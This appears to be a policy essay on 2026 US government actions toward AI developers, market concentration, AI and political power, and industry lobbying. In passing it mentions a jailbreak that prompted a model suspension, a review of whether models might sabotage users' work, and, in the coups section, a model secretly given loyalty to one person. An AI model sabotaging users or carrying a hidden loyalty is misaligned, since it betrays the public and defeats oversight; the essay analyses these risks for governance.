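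The Commerce Department normally runs export controls, but Anthropic attributed the order only to "the US government". *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) describes the suspension as Anthropic's own response to worries about China. That is misleading, because the company was complying with an order it opposed.

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The research that led to the suspension therefore came from one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, though Amazon may not have wanted that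 result.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company thought that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It had a strong commercial reason to say so, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check.

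By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 gradually, but could at first release Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

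Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. If the jailbreak had been serious, though, a long procedure would have left a dangerous model available to hundreds of millions of people. A law could allow for both speed and due process by letting the government suspend a model immediately for a few weeks, but requiring it to publish its reasons before extending the suspension.

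### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. It gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month setting up a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

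The request went further than early testing. Kundu reports that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, after the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had raised concerns. The reported aim was to let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile governments or criminals got access. Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

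OpenAI called the delay a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. It also warned that this level of government control should not become permanent. Although the government's request was voluntary, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because Anthropic had just lost two products overnight to an order from the same government.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*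 (2026), a Romanian account based on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

Losing the Pentagon as a customer mattered less to Anthropic than the effect on its other customers. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But many large companies do some work for the Pentagon, and they might avoid Claude altogether to be safe. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure.

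Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can be the source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
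| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No |
| Result | Permanent ban on enforcing the designation | The designation stays in force |

Judge Rita Lin in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon can refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it can't tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

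The appeals court interpreted the same facts differently. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

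The two decisions don't directly contradict each other on what the laws mean. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, because FASCSA covers a wider range of risks. The article adds that contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

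National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) argues that the ruling could turn a law aimed at hostile suppliers into one used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk, and under the majority's reasoning it might.

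Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the California ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is weak evidence for a prediction, because the three cases were chosen for having ended in reversals.

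The designation did not cut Anthropic off from money. The company completed its record stock-market listing in November while the designation was still in force. The case also shows that a government's power over a developer may not make AI safer, because here the government used that power to try to remove limits the developer had set on itself.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what companies should do:

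- monitor what their models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- bring in an independent external auditor
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the results

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord therefore doesn't cover Microsoft and Amazon, which together own about 30% of the world's AI chips and which other developers rely on for compute.

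Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord has since gained some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The companies write these standards and choose the auditors themselves, so meeting every deadline would be little evidence that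 the checks are strict.

Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites an evaluation that found some AI companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House much better than others. It also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, and gave competitive pressure as a reason.

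Still, a public promise can have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that announced an audit and never carried it out would risk both kinds of action.

Rugaber and colleagues report that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. The administration's other plans point towards light regulation. It has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the framework by July. If Congress does enact it, California could lose the power to fine developers, and the voluntary accord would matter more.

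### What countries without chips or developers can do

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers in Europe and Asia lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in. A country without frontier developers can't order a company to stop a training run, and a country that makes neither advanced chips nor the machines used to make them can't threaten to withhold either.

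A government can decide what AI companies sell to its people even if it does not fund them. Italy had not invested in OpenAI and had no comparable developer, but in March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

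A government can govern an AI company it does not fund when its market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying. If a developer makes $500 million a year in profit in a country whose rules cost $50 million to follow, it will probably comply. If it makes only $20 million there, it will do better to leave. The EU, with about 450 million people, can therefore demand much more than Italy could alone. A small country can get some of the same benefit by copying EU rules, since developers that already follow them would pay little extra to comply.

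Companies sometimes keep products out of a regulated market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Controlling sales also does little to restrict open-weight models, which people can download from other countries, and it does not protect a country from harm that a model first causes abroad.

### How much the oversight bodies have to spend

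The best-known public bodies that test frontier AI are tiny compared with the companies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The table compares approximate figures from 2024 and 2025 with Anthropic's current compute spending of almost $40 billion a year.

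| Body | Money | Staff | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year ($88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | 19 hours |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in starting funds ($53 million) | About 125, including staff who promote AI | 12 hours |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | A few dozen | 2 hours |

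The three sums add up to $151 million, less than 0.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. The British institute has the most money but the least legal power. Like CAISI, it depends on companies agreeing to give it access, whereas the EU AI Office can help the Commission demand access.

A regulator doesn't need to match a developer's budget, because it doesn't have to build the model. It can test the finished model and require the developer to produce and pay for much of the evidence. The FDA, for example, spends a little over $2 billion a year overseeing medicines for people, roughly 2% of the approximately $100 billion that American drug companies spend on research.

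Even two per cent of the $47 billion that Anthropic may spend on research compute in the coming year would be $940 million, about six times what the three bodies have together.

Governments may lack trusted experts even more than money for compute. Before Fable 5's launch, according to Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, but the report that led to the suspension came from Amazon. Anthropic and the government then disagreed about how serious the finding was, and no public body gave an independent verdict. To give one, a government needs experts whom both sides would believe, and it has to compete for them with companies that pay in shares. A senior researcher at the UK institute earns up to about £145,000 a year, while the average Anthropic employee holds shares worth about $44 million.

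Public bodies are also politically fragile. Wallsten notes that the US government dismantled its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, in less than two years. He proposes an independent research institute with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year, a sum Anthropic spends on compute in under three hours. The institute would study whether safety rules change companies' behaviour, and would need no access to their models. Its findings could help a regulator decide what to ask for, but someone else would still have to test the models.

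### Foundations and embedded evaluators

Foundations already pay for much of the independent research on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders. In October 2025 ten other American foundations announced Humanity AI, a joint five-year programme worth $500 million. That averages $100 million a year, more than the British institute's budget, although much of it is for education, culture and jobs.

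Donors can quickly support work that a government would rather avoid, but they can't make a company open its files. Some also have money in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, which has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI risks, holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

This problem could grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They own about a tenth of the company, which investors valued at roughly $1.5 trillion, so the pledge is worth around $120 billion on paper. If 1% of that went to AI oversight, it would be eight times the combined funds of the three public bodies. Anthropic's founders would then be the main source of money for overseeing Anthropic and its competitors. Wallsten proposes an endowment that donors can't take back,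 so that they lose their influence once they have paid.

Some evaluators work inside the companies or with confidential material. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage their users' work, including parts the public did not see. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access.

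Nuclear power has a stronger version of this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. A plant's owner can't send the inspectors away. An AI evaluator working at a company by invitation risks losing access after a harsh report. The accord's external auditors will have a similar problem, since the companies they check will hire them. A public body could instead collect fees from all developers and assign the auditors itself.

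### Does dependence on AI companies weaken a regulator?

Critics argue that a government can't firmly regulate companies it needs. The American government uses AI companies' models, takes their compute credits for the Genesis Mission and relies on their researchers to explain what new models can do. Claude was already running in classified military systems when the Pentagon dispute began. At the signing of the accord, Trump praised the companies for economic growth. Their shares also make up much of the stock market in which Americans keep their savings.

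Wallsten cites a model by the political economist Steven Callander in which waiting can make this worse. Regulators need time to learn how a new industry works, but the industry uses that time to gain political power. If it gains power faster than regulators learn, it will be too powerful to regulate by the time they know how.

Regulators in other industries depend on the companies they oversee and still rule against them. Company fees pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget and a large part of the FDA's drug reviews, but the law sets the fees, so a company can't withhold them after a decision it dislikes. Relying on companies for expertise is harder to fix with a law, because regulatory staff who may want a job at Anthropic or OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

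The events of 2026 support part of this reply. The US government suspended two of Anthropic's models and excluded the company from military contracts, even though it was using Anthropic's technology. But the Pentagon acted because Anthropic's limits interfered with military operations, and the dispute gave it no reason to be strict with a developer that accepts its terms. Military dependence may therefore change what a government uses its powers for more than it stops the government from using them.

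The Pentagon also had other suppliers. It had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Dropping Anthropic would have been much harder if no other company could build a model good enough for the armed forces.

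## What does concentrated AI capital do to political power?

Concentrated AI capital could weaken democratic control in four ways. The leading developers could pull so far ahead that nobody can compete with them. Governments could need their citizens less, and would-be dictators could need fewer soldiers and officials. AI companies could also spend money to shape the law, which is the easiest of the four to measure today. The case for the other three relies on economic theory, the history of oil states and failed coups, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

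| Mechanism | What there is evidence for now | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders pull away | Very high fixed costs, and five companies with a growing share of the world's AI chips | AI that does AI research makes the lead permanent |
| Governments need citizens less | Some oil states neglect their people, though researchers dispute how far oil is the cause | AI replaces most paid work |
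| Leaders need less cooperation | Soldiers and officials have stopped coups by refusing orders | AI can do enough of their work |
| Companies buy influence | Record lobbying, and about $117 million spent on the 2026 elections | The money changes which laws Congress passes |

Concentration can also mean different things. A developer may outgrow its competitors or become too powerful for its government to overrule. A government may take control of every developer, or one country may have AI that others lack. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it showed that it could still overrule a leading developer, but also that it could cut off users in every other country.

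### How the leading developers could pull away

The economic argument starts with fixed costs, which a developer has to pay however many customers it has:

1. Developing frontier models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, while serving one more customer costs very little.
2. A developer with more customers spreads the fixed cost over more sales. A research bill of $47 billion takes 47% of revenue at a company that sells $100 billion a year, but 188% at one that sells $25 billion.
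3. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model, and either brings in more customers.
4. If AI does much of the research, the company with the best model can also build the next one sooner.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for general-purpose models, found fierce competition among the leading developers. It also found large economies of scale and scope, which could lead to more concentration later. The economies of scope arise because a developer can serve lawyers, programmers and doctors with one model instead of building a separate one for each.

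A growing market usually makes room for more companies, but the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why it may not when companies compete by spending more on quality. If the AI market grows fourfold and a frontier model costs the same as before, the market can support about four times as many developers. But developers have so far chosen to spend more on research, and if each responds to that growth by spending four times as much, the market can support no more of them than before.

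CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper by an American security think tank, describes several possible futures for the AI market without predicting one. It finds that chips, data centres and models are already fairly concentrated, and that deals between suppliers and customers could make them more so. Much depends on who the customers are and whether they keep paying for the best closed models or settle for cheap ones that are good enough. A developer could also earn more by using its best model itself than by selling it, which would make the risks harder for governments to see.

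The fourth step, in which AI speeds up AI research, would matter most. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once the two are of similar size. They add that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead grows proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path.

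The table shows how this would work for a developer that always stays three months ahead of its nearest competitor:

| Time in which AI capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

If the doubling time stayed the same, the ratio would too, so fast growth widens the gap only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. It may not, because researchers also need chips and experiments, which more AI researchers can't immediately provide. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and political power, expect slower progress for such reasons. They think several developers and countries will stay in the race, and the first to automate AI research won't automatically get an enormous lead.

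The best objection to this argument is that competition erodes profits. A developer can't charge much more than a competitor with a similar model, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 despite $16.3 billion in revenue, which is good evidence that the leading developers aren't yet earning monopoly profits.

An industry can be concentrated without being profitable. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, yet Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024. The American government would still find it hard to let Boeing fail, because its armed forces rely on Boeing's aircraft and Airbus could not quickly build enough airliners to replace Boeing's.

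CNAS warns that something similar could happen in AI. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all relied on one provider, a government could threaten to shut it down but could hardly carry out the threat. This has not happened yet, since the Pentagon had other suppliers when it dropped Anthropic.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI could give rich countries the same bad incentives that oil has given some poor ones. They call this the intelligence curse:

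1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior ones.
2. Companies earn their money from AI systems instead of employees, and governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.
3. Schools, hospitals and roads no longer pay for themselves by making citizens more productive.
4. People without wages have little to bargain with, because nobody fears a strike by workers it doesn't need.
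5. Governments and companies stop investing in people. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind one that didn't.

The argument depends most on the first step. Drago and Laine cite a forecast from an economic model by Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse as AI takes over nearly all tasks. In another forecast from the same study, people keep some tasks that AI can't do, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

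Tax records would show whether the second step was happening. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' revenue starts to look more like that of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Resource income alone can't explain how a government treats its people.

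Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt build a welfare state to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that this incentive would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could identify opponents early and use drones against an uprising.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. Haber and Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries can mislead, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up relying on oil. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

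Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only around the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil. When governments nationalised the industry, rulers got the money themselves, and oil-rich autocracies became less likely than other autocracies to turn into democracies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI wealth on politics will depend on who receives it. It now goes mainly to companies and their shareholders. A government that took most of the profits would resemble an oil state more closely than one that taxed companies in the ordinary way.

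The institutions a country has before the money arrives also seem to matter. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. This is encouraging for rich democracies, though none has yet had to cope with losing most of its paid work.

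Votes are the most important protection. Drago and Laine accept that governments look after people for two reasons: people bring in revenue, and they can remove their rulers. AI directly threatens the revenue but not the power to remove rulers. Pensioners show how much votes can achieve. They pay little tax on wages, yet OECD countries spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions. The intelligence curse is therefore a more convincing forecast for autocracies than for democracies, unless citizens first lose their political rights because of their economic weakness.

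Ordinary people who own shares would also profit from AI, but much less than rich shareholders would. About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds, according to the Federal Reserve, but the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the value. If share prices doubled, a family with $50,000 in an index fund would gain $50,000, less than one year's median pay for a full-time American worker. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that capital and land are already distributed much more unequally than income, so a shift of income from workers to owners would increase inequality unless governments redistributed it.

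### AI and the people whose refusal stops coups

Power also depends on whom rulers need to fight for them. Drago and Laine give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could again reduce the number of people a ruler needs:

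1. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country afterwards.
2. Those people can refuse, and the fear that they will refuse discourages many attempts.
3. AI could take over much of the work of armies and government departments.
4. AI systems could be loyal to one person instead of the law.
5. A small group could then seize or keep power without persuading many others to help.

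Good historical evidence supports the first two steps. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers still met and voted against it within about three hours, which the constitutional court later partly credited to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

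The later steps are forecasts. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of government could openly order AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could secretly give a model a loyalty that officials don't notice when they buy it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning and persuasion.

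These dangers increase with concentration. If five developers have similar models, officials can use one company's AI to check another's, and a group that controls one model has no great advantage. If a single company or government project is far ahead, outsiders may be unable to tell what its systems can do or whom they serve.

The strongest objection is that states still have the armed forces and the law. Anthropic may be worth more than most countries produce in a year, but it has no police, and a government can arrest its managers. The power company can also disconnect its data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading company might one day build an automated army from nothing, but this is the most speculative version of the argument. The company would need factories, raw materials and land, and a government would have time to notice.

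The objection is weaker when applied to people who already hold office. A president who wants to ignore an election result already has legal command of the armed forces, and AI would reduce the number of officers who could stop him. Legal safeguards therefore have to be in place early, for example requirements that military AI refuse illegal orders and that no single person be able to change its instructions. If outsiders could verify how such a system would behave, it might be a better safeguard than a frightened soldier.

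Companies can also act as a check on a government by refusing to supply it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. But this also meant that a private company was deciding what an elected government's armed forces could do, and people who welcome that check may not trust every other developer with the same power.

### Lobbying and election spending

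Companies can influence politics long before AI replaces soldiers or most workers. They can hire lobbyists, and they or their owners can fund election campaigns. If lawmakers then give them more favourable rules, the companies keep more of their profits and have more to spend on lobbying and campaigns.

The table shows what American companies spent on federal lobbying. The figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (which summarises the Financial Times), and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A dash means the sources give no figure.

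| Company | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | $5.9 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | – |
| Nvidia | $3.9 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a quarterly record on lobbying in the third quarter. They reported a combined $5.8 million in their filings, but the watchdog group POGO put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

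Lobbying is very cheap for these companies. In nine months, Anthropic spent $5.6 million on it, or about 0.03% of what it spent on compute. The spending could still do harm, since a small sum can be worthwhile if it changes one clause in a law. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense doesn't show that a company got what it wanted. Listing a bill in a filing also doesn't show whether the company supported it.

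Much more money went into the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections but can't give money to candidates. Two networks of such groups took opposite sides on AI:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules instead of separate state laws | Stricter oversight and a larger role for states |
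| Main donors | Investors tied to Andreessen Horowitz ($100 million), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published a few days after the vote, reports the spending and results. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* identify the donors. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the groups. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

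The percentage of Leading the Future's candidates who won is a poor measure of its influence, because many of them ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. Races where the money could plausibly have mattered are more informative, and their results are mixed.

In New York, Leading the Future's Democratic group spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. A group funded by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost the primary by 35% to 39%, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. In a Montana Republican primary, a candidate lost by 30 points after an AI-funded group spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. In South Carolina, the industry spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate, who lost in a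 strongly Republican state.

At least 74% of the two sides' spending on federal candidates up to 20 October went to primaries. This makes sense for a donor, because few people vote in primaries and the winner is often certain to take the seat. The advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 approach of talking about whatever voters already cared about. Voters could therefore see an advertisement without learning who had paid for it or why.

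The best objection is that voters can reject well-funded candidates, and in 2026 they often did. The Straits Times' *US midterms* found that most of the largest donors gained little from their spending. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, including $205 million for a Senate candidate in Texas who lost. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns a frontier AI developer, so counting only groups that campaign on AI greatly understates what AI owners spent. One bad year for Republicans doesn't show that political money is useless, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it.

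Public opinion had turned against the industry by then. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups changed their tactics in response to the backlash. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit.

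Money may buy access even when it doesn't win elections. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says in KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that such spending helps determine who is "at the table" when lawmakers write laws. An experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016) supports him. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When it told them the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part.

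Access is most useful for stopping a law. A bill has to pass both the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes, and the president can veto it. An industry that is content with the current rules only has to win at one of those stages. However, candidates don't always side with their supporters. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

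AI companies do not all want the same laws, which limits what any one of them can achieve. In the election, Public First outspent its opponents. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, whom Infobae quotes as saying that all the money is on the side of having no regulation. But technology donors paid for most of both campaigns, and both networks support AI development. A CNBC poll found that 52% of registered voters want companies to pause work on advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and neither network campaigned for a pause.

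### The case for having only a few developers

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would rather have a few large developers than many small ones. A regulator can put inspectors in five companies but probably not in 500. Large data centres are also easier to find than small ones. CNAS notes that a more decentralised market could make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on good safety practices.

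The risk of a reckless decision also rises with the number of developers. Suppose each one has a 2% chance per year of releasing something very harmful, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>, or about 10% for five developers and 64% for fifty. The real chances aren't independent, since developers copy each other's methods and watch each other's mistakes, but the risk probably still rises with the number of developers.

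Competition can make each developer less careful too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can take fewer precautions to finish sooner, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, because each has to take more risks to have a chance of winning. The model assumes that the winner gets nearly everything, so it applies less well to a market in which the second-best developer also earns billions.

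A small group could also agree to slow AI development. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a partial precedent. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and DuPont made about a quarter. But those companies could sell substitutes, whereas AI developers have no equally profitable alternative to better AI. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, but these were separate decisions, so they are weak evidence about whether competitors would slow down together.

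Companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law by forming a cartel. Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied in 2026 for legal protection for competitors that share information. CNAS wants the government to explain when developers may cooperate on safety. An exemption would need public supervision, because companies could use safety meetings to agree on prices or on rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

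Five AI companies are easier to oversee than fifty, but also easier for a president to pressure. The case for concentration is therefore strongest if the main danger is an accident or misuse by outsiders, and weakest if it is the developers themselves or the government that controls them.

### Why solving one problem can make another worse

A policy that makes companies more equal may make countries less equal, or give a government too much power over its own citizens. The table shows the likely effects of five policies, judged from incentives because most of these policies are untried on frontier AI.

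| Policy | Among companies | Between companies and their government | Among countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break up the largest developers | Less concentrated | The government gains power | Foreign developers may catch up |
| Merge developers into one national project | Only one is left | Whoever leads the government gains power | That country may pull ahead |
| Restrict chip exports | Little change at home | The government gains power over chipmakers | More concentrated, if the restrictions work |
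| Release models as open weights | Less concentrated | Both lose control over who uses the models | Less concentrated |
| Let competitors cooperate on safety | They could become a cartel | Depends on public supervision | Little change unless foreign developers join |

The conflict is clearest with a national project, which would end the race between American companies and remove the risk that one of them becomes too powerful for the state to control. But it would also put the most capable AI under one chain of command, which Davidson and his colleagues fear, and it could push China to start its own project.

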